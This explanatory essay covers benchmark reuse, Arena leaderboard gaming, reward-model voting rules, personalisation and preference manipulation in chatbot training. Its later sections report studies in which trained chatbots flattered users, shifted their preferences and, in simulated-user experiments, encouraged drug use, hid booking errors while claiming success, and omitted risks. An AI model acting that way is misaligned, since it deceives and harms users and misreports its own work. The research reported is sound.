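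New tests are expensive when people have to judge the replies, so theorists have looked for safe ways to reuse old ones. Their methods limit how much developers learn from each result. Suppose a team with a fixed plan gets ten yes-or-no answers from the test with 10,000 questions. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so the team can end up with at most 1,024 different models, and the margin is again about 2.3 points. If the team sees ten exact scores instead, far more sequences are possible, and the margin that the same reasoning can guarantee widens to 6.9 points.

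Dwork and colleagues built this idea into a method called Thresholdout. Developers measure each model on their training data, and the method checks that score against the holdout set. If the two scores are close, developers learn only that. If not, they receive the holdout score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of checks they can safely make grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few checks reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

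Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows participants a new score only when it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a participant can see only about 100 new scores, however many entries they submit. They also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 entries from a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The ranking hardly changed, so the method had little downside. The Ladder's protection weakens if one participant opens many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

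All these guarantees cover only errors due to chance. They don't correct a bias that users share, such as the preference for flattery that may have helped the GPT-4o update pass its A/B test.

### How much harm reuse has done

The theory describes the worst case, and in practice reuse has usually done much less harm. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that used fresh data to check about a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers rebuilt two heavily used image tests with new pictures. Scores fell, but models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones.

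Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who act only on clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. Choosing the best of several models also inflates the winner's score less when the models are similar. If ten variants give nearly the same answers, luck affects their scores in nearly the same way, so it has less influence on which one wins. In the earlier example, if the variants shared three-quarters of the variance in their errors, the winner's score would be 7.7 points too high instead of 15.4.

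Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much choosing settings on the test set inflates scores, using 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 training settings, then compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model had the same advantage.

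The researchers drew the 30 settings at random, so this experiment leaves out the more dangerous kind of reuse, in which each result guides the next choice. They also warn that a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one that was not.

These benchmarks have correct answers. On a test based on votes, a chatbot can also gain by learning what the voters like.

### How blind votes become ratings

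Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known test based on votes. Since 2023, its visitors have chosen between two anonymous models' answers to their questions, as on Compar:IA. The operators calculate ratings by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, because a win rate alone ignores how strong a model's opponents are. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons gets a rating of about 1,370 if its opponents are rated 1,300, but about 1,270 if they are rated 1,200.

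Visitors keep asking new questions, which makes the test harder to memorise, but a rating still depends partly on luck. With about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, it has a standard error of 10 points, as in the example with ten variants. The variants also answer different questions from different people, so their similarity offers little protection against this luck.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

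*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of Arena's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that developers could test several anonymous variants at once and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4.

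To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two scores. If the published error margins are the usual 95% intervals, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. A developer who publishes only the better score still benefits from such a gap. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that may partly reflect a real difference.

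The paper's simulation is less useful. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Both figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ.

Testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Old questions help predict new ones because some are repeated. 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

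To measure the value of this data, the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
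| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take the contrast as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But MMLU doesn't test conversation, and a chatbot could get better at answering people's questions in general without its MMLU score changing. Testing the three versions on conversations from an unrelated site would help settle whether the overfitting is real.

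Ratings can also become outdated. Questions in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left the site early was rated on a different mix of questions. In the researchers' simulation of four models, removing one halfway through a shift in the mix of questions changed the ranking of the others.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that ran the site, disputed many of the paper's claims. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. By its estimate, testing 50 variants raises the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes arrive. This is plausible, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about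 14 points too high before new votes arrived.

LMArena also objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the results in the table don't show how much Arena data would raise a model's rating on Arena itself. The two sides' figures on who receives the data differ less than their dispute suggests. LMArena puts open models' share at 40.9%, and Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

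The larger disagreement is about variants that really differ. LMArena thinks it is good that testing helps developers find the version people prefer. For a persona, the benefit depends on whether a vote on a short exchange with an anonymous chatbot predicts what the same person would want from that chatbot over months.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Two versions of one model can score very differently on such a test, as Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick showed in April 2025. The announcement cited an Arena rating of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison at first took this for the released model's rank, then corrected himself.

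LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta said it had tuned the version for conversation. The released model came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

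A difference of 30 places is probably too large to be due to luck. More votes would probably have confirmed that visitors liked the experimental version, but its rank was a poor guide to the model people could download. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from style, because Meta may have changed other things.

### Arena's rules in 2026

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, would now exclude a variant like the experimental Maverick. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use or that their developers promise to release within two weeks. A developer who makes this promise must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

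Developers can still publish scores selectively on Arena. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena lets developers test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. It also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

If a model received votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, LMArena proposed 2,000 fresh votes for developers who tested more than ten variants in parallel. Suppose the winner of the ten-variant example has 1,200 old votes and a score 15 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes with equal weight would cut the error to about 6 points. Discarding the old votes would remove the error, but it is unclear from the rules whether Arena does this.

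The April rules also allowed the developer of a public model to choose the model's system prompt, which can change a persona without changing the weights. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, no longer mentions this option. Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, so finding out how well the current rules work would require a new audit.

### Correcting ratings for style

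A model that follows all these rules can still win votes through its formatting. In August 2024, the site's operators introduced a correction called style control, which they described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

The operators estimate w and the ratings together from the votes. If longer answers win 55% of votes between otherwise equal models, w accounts for that advantage and the models get equal ratings. LMSYS found that the correction changed the ranking. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

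The French votes from Compar:IA suggest how much style could affect scores. A one-standard-deviation increase is worth about 14 Elo points for length, 18 for bold text and 6 for emoji. If Arena's visitors had the same tastes, increasing all three by that much would gain about 38 points, more than twice the error from picking the best of ten equal variants.

Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers, in which case the correction also removes some credit for quality. The correction could be tested directly by entering two versions of a model that differ only in style and checking whether their corrected ratings agree. Discouragingly, Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting the French ranking for presentation did not bring it closer to outside tests of ability.

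The correction also covers only the features in the formula. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can exploit preferences for lists, links, bold text and emoji to climb rankings such as Arena's. Even if Arena corrected for all of these, a developer could still gain from a feature the formula leaves out, such as flattery.

It isn't even clear which features a persona rating should correct for. Warmth, brevity and humour are part of what developers are trying to improve, so they would learn very little about the persona from a rating that removed the effect of every kind of style.

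## Users who want different partners

People also disagree about how much warmth, brevity or humour they want from a chatbot. The usual reward model gives each reply a single score, so training has to resolve these disagreements, and how it does so determines which persona repeated testing moves towards.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

When raters disagree, fitting one set of scores to their choices works like an election. Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule as essentially the Borda count, in which a reply's score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. If comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give every reply any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies exactly by their Borda scores.

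A small change to one reply's score changes the training penalty in proportion to the gap between the reply's predicted and actual average win rates. At the best fit, no small change reduces the penalty, so the predicted and actual rates are equal for every reply. A reply's predicted rate rises with its score, so the reply with the higher actual rate must also have the higher score.

Suppose 55% of users rank a blunt reply first, a neutral one second and a gushing one last. The other 45% rank neutral first, gushing second and blunt last. The table shows how often each reply wins, its Borda score and the score that Bradley-Terry training would give it, with the blunt reply's score set to zero.

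| Reply | Against blunt | Against neutral | Against gushing | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Neutral | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Gushing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A majority prefers the blunt reply to each of its rivals, but the neutral reply gets the highest score because it always beats the gushing one. The fitted scores imply that the neutral reply beats the blunt one 63% of the time, when it actually wins 45%. Optimisation enlarges this error, so a chatbot that starts by giving the three replies equally often and is trained with λ = 0.1 ends up giving the neutral one 99.5% of the time. If the developers had left out the gushing reply, which nobody ranks first, the blunt reply would have scored highest.

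Neutral may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of users rank blunt last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours replies most people find acceptable, which critics say gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. Reasonable people could choose either way, but a developer who fits a reward model makes this choice, perhaps without noticing.

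A routine data-cleaning step can reverse the result. Some developers have several people judge each pair of replies and keep only the majority verdict, treating the minority's votes as noise. The reward model then ranks each reply by how many others it beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The blunt reply beats both of the others and the neutral reply beats only the gushing one, so training on the same raters' votes now produces a blunt chatbot.

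Real reward models can violate even the Borda rule. They compute every score from the same weights, so a change that improves one score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank one reply below another even when every rater preferred the first.

### How unwanted replies decide the winner

Whether the blunt or the neutral reply scores higher also depends on how many gushing replies the raters see. The neutral reply's win rate is 45 points higher than the blunt reply's against a gushing reply, and 5 points lower against any other reply. If developers draw both replies in each comparison at random from the chatbot's output, the blunt and neutral replies score equally when 10% of the output is gushing. Even if the raters' preferences stay the same, the blunt reply scores higher when that share is 5%, and the neutral reply scores higher when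 it is 15%.

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and a language model constantly produces them by paraphrasing itself. Ten versions of the same effusive condolence count as ten separate candidates, and the neutral reply beats each of them.

Each round of training changes the chatbot's output, so it also changes which replies are compared in the next round. In the example, the first round favours neutral replies and almost eliminates gushing ones. New comparisons between the remaining replies then favour blunt ones by 0.2 points. The developers would see training change direction and might conclude that users' tastes had shifted.

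Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, propose giving a reply less weight when many others resemble it. They prove that, with this weighting, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the scores. Developers would still have to decide which replies count as similar. This is difficult for a persona, because two condolences may differ only in a joke that some users would hate.

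### Versions that win in a circle

Sometimes no reply beats all the others. Suppose a chatbot's users fall into three equal groups.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Brisk | Warm | Playful |
| One-third | Warm | Playful | Brisk |
| One-third | Playful | Brisk | Warm |

Two of the three groups prefer brisk to warm, two prefer warm to playful, and two prefer playful to brisk. Each user's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

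A developer who starts with the playful persona and tests each new version only against the last one could release the warm persona, then the brisk one, then the playful one again. Each release beats the one before it by 67% to 33%, a lead of 0.69 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. The three leads add up to 2.08 points, which implies that the newest version would beat the original 89% of the time, even though they are the same persona.

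*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same 67% majorities to show why no reward model can represent a cycle. The differences between a reward model's scores must add up to zero around any loop, but here the log-odds add up to 2.08. A reward model trained equally on all three pairings would give the three personas the same score, so optimising against it would not favour any of them. Progress appears endless only when developers compare each version with the one before it.

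Testing each new version against older ones, not just its predecessor, would expose the cycle. The brisk persona beats the warm one but loses to the original playful one by 67% to 33%, so one extra test would reveal the cycle before the series returned to the playful persona. Testing against a fixed outside model also helps, because a series that returned to an earlier persona would return to its earlier win rate against that model. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the rising win rate against GPT-4o therefore rules out such a return between the third and seventh versions. The narrow wins over each predecessor could not rule it out.

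Cycles in majority preferences remain even when a reward model distinguishes more finely between personas. If it doesn't distinguish warm from playful, it gives them the same score, which hides the cycle. Once it does, no set of scores can fit all three majority preferences. Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues, and found that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

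They also prove that if developers keep retraining the reward model and the chatbot together, the process can settle only when every reply the chatbot still gives has the same score. They consider this outcome degenerate because the reward model no longer ranks anything. But a chatbot that had found the single best reply would also meet this condition, so developers cannot tell whether the process has succeeded or failed from the fact that it has settled.

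### How often preferences form cycles

Three replies can be ranked in six ways. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) found by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They also proved that for a fixed number of labelers, at least three, a cycle among some of the replies becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows.

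The cycles in that second result come from asking only a few people about many replies of similar quality, and asking more people would make them rarer. The proof assumes that each labeler draws a ranking at random from Luce's model, in which every reply has a weight and those with larger weights tend to come first. In this model the whole population's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so its majorities can't form a cycle. Cycles like the one in the table, by contrast, would remain however many users the developer asked.

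In real votes, how often one candidate beats every other head-to-head varies widely. Researchers usually count these winners because without one there must be a cycle or a tie. *BallotRank* (2026) reports such a winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of its elections overall but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city tied with a rival but lost to none, so ties explain many of the missing winners. Cities, like personas, can be good in several unrelated ways, which may make them a closer comparison than politicians, but this is a guess.

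Most of the evidence from chatbots compares whole models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three lower-ranked models in 33,000 early conversations from Chatbot Arena. With 20 models, that is about 170 conversations per pair, so each win rate has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points and the cycle could be due to chance. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), which also used Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the analysis, though the models did not form a fully consistent order.

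In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found a cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes that was larger than sampling noise could explain. A cyclic component means only that the log-odds around some loops don't add up to zero, which can happen without a cycle. It happens with the blunt, neutral and gushing replies, where one reply beats all the others.

Xing shows that raters with identical values can also produce this pattern if some differences are harder to notice than others. Suppose all raters would, on careful reflection, rank a frank reply first, a neutral one second and a gushing one last. If they easily see what is wrong with the gushing reply when comparing it with the neutral one, but tend to miss it when comparing it with the frank one, the neutral reply can get the highest score even though the frank reply wins against each of the others. Nobody can tell from the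 votes alone whether raters disagree or are overlooking something.

Changing the criterion can also create a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built its test data this way, choosing three replies so that each beat the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. A company could create a cycle by accident if it judged one release mainly on warmth, the next on accuracy and a third on humour.

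### Strong and weak preferences

A pairwise choice shows which reply a user prefers but little about how strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much users can lose as a result. They assume that every reply has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each user, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with k × u as the score, where k (β in the paper) measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With k = 5, a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and a reply worth 0.2 over a reply worth 0 in 73%. The first preference is five times as strong as the second, but its win rate is only about twice as far above 50%.

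Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer brisk replies, valuing them at 0.2 and gentle ones at 0. The other 30% value gentle replies at 1 and brisk ones at 0. Brisk replies win 51.4% of all comparisons, so strong optimisation makes the chatbot brisk. Users' average utility is then 0.14, compared with 0.30 for a gentle chatbot.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. If every user were almost indifferent, valuing brisk replies 0.011 more than gentle ones, brisk would also win 51.4% of comparisons, and in that case it would be the right choice. When each user supplies one comparison, the two populations produce identical data.

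Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population on which it does worst. In the example above, the ratio is 2.1. The table shows how distortion grows with k, given unlimited data.

| Method | Free to move any distance from the reference model | Limited in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about k, at most a multiple of k² | Can grow exponentially with k |
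| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About k/2 | About k/2 |

The exact lower limit in the middle column is k/2 × (1 + e^−k)/(1 − e^−k), or about 2.5 when k = 5. So for some populations, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. With a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two replies in a comparison are not drawn independently. The replies may not be independent when developers pick pairs that seem informative.

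These worst cases show that RLHF can fail even when raters are honest, data are unlimited and the only aim is to satisfy people on average. They don't measure how much the users of any real chatbot lose.

Developers could reduce the loss by collecting more than one comparison from each person. If half of users always prefer blunt replies and half always prefer gentle ones, each style wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if everyone chose at random. A second comparison distinguishes the two cases, because people with settled tastes repeat their choice, while people choosing at random do so only half the time. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of tastes. Developers would only need to also record which choices came from the same person.

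The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but response times were more informative, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. People comparing chatbot replies would spend much of their time reading, so developers would have to separate reading time from decision time.

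### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning drops the single score. Developers train a model to predict, for any two replies, the probability that people prefer the first. They then look for the chatbot that does best against its toughest opponent:

choose the chatbot that maximises the lowest value, over all possible rivals, of P(its reply beats the rival's)

In practice the chatbot plays against versions of itself. A rival can always copy the chatbot and win half the time, so the best guaranteed win rate is 50%. At the solution, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, no rival wins more than half the time.

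Nash learning always chooses the blunt reply in the blunt, neutral and gushing example, however many gushing replies there are. In the cycle, it gives brisk, warm and playful replies a third of the time each. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the solution is a mixture exactly when no reply beats every other.

The case for the method rests on this consistency with majorities, its low distortion and some experimental support. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a test on summarising text in which a model trained with Nash learning beat the same model trained with RLHF 59.8% of the time. The test suits Nash learning, which optimises win rates, and a summary has much less personality than a conversation.

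The method's solutions can be unattractive for a persona. When the blunt reply wins, the 45% of users who rank it last get their least favourite reply in every conversation, whereas the Borda count would have given them their favourite. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the chatbot has to randomise when there is no majority winner. Randomising is harmless for jokes, but a user whose chatbot is brisk on Monday and playful on Tuesday doesn't have a partner with a stable character.

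Training is also harder. The mathematical guarantees often apply only to the average of all the versions produced during training. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) notes that deploying that average would take enormous storage and computation, so the final version needs to converge. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simpler methods lacked guarantees of efficient learning, largely because they don't explore enough different replies. The method it proposes has such a guarantee and beat the alternatives tested on a model with eight billion parameters.

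Nash learning still relies on preferences from the same raters. If a majority of them prefer flattery to every alternative, the solution is a chatbot that always flatters.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users cared enough about the old persona to object, and the company brought GPT-4o back. It later retired the model.

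A new model can win a comparison with the previous version and still disappoint many people. After its GPT-4o update failed that spring, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". If 65% of them had preferred a new model, 175 million would have preferred the old one. Even if only 1% had preferred the old one, that would have been five million people, easily enough for a loud protest.

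The protest is therefore good evidence that tastes differed and that some people felt strongly. It can't show how many did, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to write in. It also can't show how much of the objection was to the persona. The models also differed in ability, some people dislike losing anything they are used to, and GPT-5 scored much lower on OpenAI's tests of sycophancy, so some users may have missed being flattered. A better test would have given users both models under neutral names for several weeks and recorded which one each person kept choosing.

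Bringing GPT-4o back served users who wanted it without changing the default for anyone else. Neither a majority vote between the two models nor a new model midway between them could have done that.

### One persona for each group or each user

Personalisation removes the need for users to agree on one target. In the 55/45 example, a blunt persona for one group and a neutral one for the other would give every user their first choice. In the cycle, three personas would do the same. The users of each persona would then share a target, and developers could ask whether the testing loop approaches it.

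The simplest way to offer users different partners is a menu of personalities. OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities for ChatGPT in 2025. Users could already give it written instructions about how to behave, and the company also planned to let them adjust its behaviour with feedback during a conversation. With a menu, each user has to choose only once, but they have to know what they want, and they may want different things in different conversations.

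Each personality a company offers also needs its own tests. Detecting a 52.5% win rate takes 1,600 comparisons, so testing five personalities takes 8,000. Unpopular personalities are slow to test. "Nerdy", the personality at the centre of ChatGPT's goblin problem, produced 2.5% of responses, so a company sampling comparisons from all its traffic would need 64,000 to get 1,600 from Nerdy conversations.

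Developers can also infer groups from ratings. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual approach sorts raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then trains a reward model for each group. An alternative skips the sorting and fits a small set of reward models whose combined rankings match the observed split among raters. If 55% of people prefer blunt replies, reward models carrying 55% of the weight should score them higher. The system can then show users several replies, let them pick a persona, or pick one for them at random, though random choice again gives up a stable character.

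Training a separate reward model for every user would take too much data. Few users will supply the roughly 2,000 comparisons that even Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. Researchers therefore use mostly the same reward model for all users and describe each user with a few numbers, such as how much weight they give to brevity or warmth. Halpern and colleagues report that a handful of a user's choices can be enough to estimate these numbers.

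Suppose each choice matches the user's settled taste 80% of the time, as the repeated ratings of personalised replies suggested. A system that asks five questions about bluntness and takes the majority answer would classify about 94% of users correctly. Covering ten independent traits this way would take 50 questions, and the system would get all ten right for only about 55% of users. Real replies also differ in many ways at once, so each choice reveals less about any one trait. A few numbers per user can capture broad tastes, but not every preference that makes someone feel understood.

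### Whether personalisation increases agreement

A personalised reward model can learn that a particular user likes to be told they are right. Suppose one-fifth of users choose the reply that agrees with their errors 62% of the time, and the rest have no preference. A reward model personalised to a user in the first group would score that reply 0.5 points higher than the alternative, while a shared model would score it about 0.1 points higher. The table shows how often a chatbot trained with each model would agree with an error, if it did so 20% of the time before training.

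| Strength of optimisation (1/λ) | Shared reward, all users | Personal reward, users who like agreement | Personal reward, other users | Personal reward, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 65% | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% | 20% | 35% |

Personalisation hardly changes the average rate of sycophancy at the lower strength and reduces it at the higher one, because most users no longer receive flattery that only a minority rewarded. But the users who most like agreement now get far more of it. A company that checked only the average could report an improvement while its chatbot almost never corrected those users.

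The available measurements don't directly test whether training on personalised rewards makes a chatbot more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a description of the user increased inappropriate agreement, but they gave it to models that were already trained, whereas a personalised reward changes what a model learns to do. Researchers could train one chatbot on a shared reward and another on personal ones, then have the same users express false beliefs to both. They would need to report the results separately for users who had rewarded agreement.

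Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and that some researchers want to limit how far it goes. One possible limit is to personalise a chatbot's manner but reward accuracy in the same way for every user, so that users can choose how the chatbot corrects them but not whether it does. This works only if training can change manner without changing accuracy. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training for warmth also increased errors. A company that offers a warm persona would therefore have to test that persona's honesty separately and compare it with the brisk one on the same questions.

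## Users who are changed by the partner they rate

Months of conversation with a chatbot may change what a person wants from it. Personalisation is based on the assumption that each user arrives with settled tastes, which the system only has to discover. If conversation does change those tastes, the testing loop alters the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

People can also honestly approve of a chatbot that does them no good. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may like a reply that takes their side, then wish a week later that the chatbot had told them to apologise. Someone else may talk to a chatbot for two hours every evening and be no happier for it, or less happy because they used to spend those hours with friends. After months of reassurance, a third person may start to find ordinary frankness cold and rate it lower than they once would have.

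Developers could discover the regret by asking again a week later, and the wasted evenings by measuring mood or friendships instead of minutes of use. The change in taste is harder to detect, because that user sincerely prefers reassurance now and will still prefer it next month. Developers would have to compare the user's ratings with their own earlier ones, or with those of similar people who had not used the chatbot.

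### How a system can score higher by changing the user

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what standard training methods do when users can change. These methods usually assume a single fixed reward function, a rule that gives a value to everything the system does. The paper instead lets the reward function depend on the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can alter.

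In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values every further showing at +100. If doing nothing is always worth 0, then over five steps the system scores 0 by leaving Bob alone, as he originally wanted, and −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 by changing his preferences and showing him conspiracy theories every time.

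This can happen without the system intending to deceive Bob, as long as its score adds up his reactions over enough steps. Researchers call the number of steps the horizon. If changing a user lowers the score by C points once and raises it by g points at every later step, the change raises the total when the horizon includes more than C/g later steps. For Bob, C and g are both 100, so the change raises the total once the horizon reaches three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always score highest by changing the user.

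Most chatbot training scores one reply at a time, so it does little to reward replies that get a bad rating today but lead to better ratings next month. Companies can consider longer-term results when they choose which version to release. A company that keeps whichever version brings the most users back after 30 days could favour one that changes users' tastes in that time, even if nobody planned this. Week-long engagement tests like Meta's could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

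Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later reduces users' trust in the system. A system optimised only for the next click will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust counts only over a longer horizon. They report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

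### Which version of the user should decide

Bob's case has no neutral answer because Bob before the change disagrees with Bob after it. The table gives the total value of showing him conspiracy theories five times, depending on whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Total value | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | +300 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | +500 | Show them |
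| Bob's at the start | −500 | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to letting Bob judge at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already affected them.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example, but it wouldn't if he already believed in conspiracy theories. The system would keep showing them to him and try to revive his interest if he lost it. Retraining on new feedback would not necessarily help, because a believer would ask for more conspiracy theories. Although repeated rounds of feedback can correct a reward model that misjudges what people want, they can also confirm a preference that the chatbot created.

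Following someone's initial wishes can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that helped him achieve his ambition would make him lastingly unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, which they proposed, allows a system to act only if every version of the user would find the result at least as good as having no system. Under it, Bob's system would have to do nothing. A chatbot that helped a shy person speak up at work could be allowed if the person approved both before and after the change.

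Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are also meant to influence their users. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers alone may not show whether a change is good. If the system showed Bob honest criticism instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe a man who hated being corrected and learned to appreciate it. A developer has to decide which changes are acceptable, because the ratings can't determine this.

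### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Some of the same researchers tested what happens when a chatbot learns directly from users who reward harmful replies (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with the new version.

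They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | Advice followed by a pleasant experience of the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
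| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all these conversations. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

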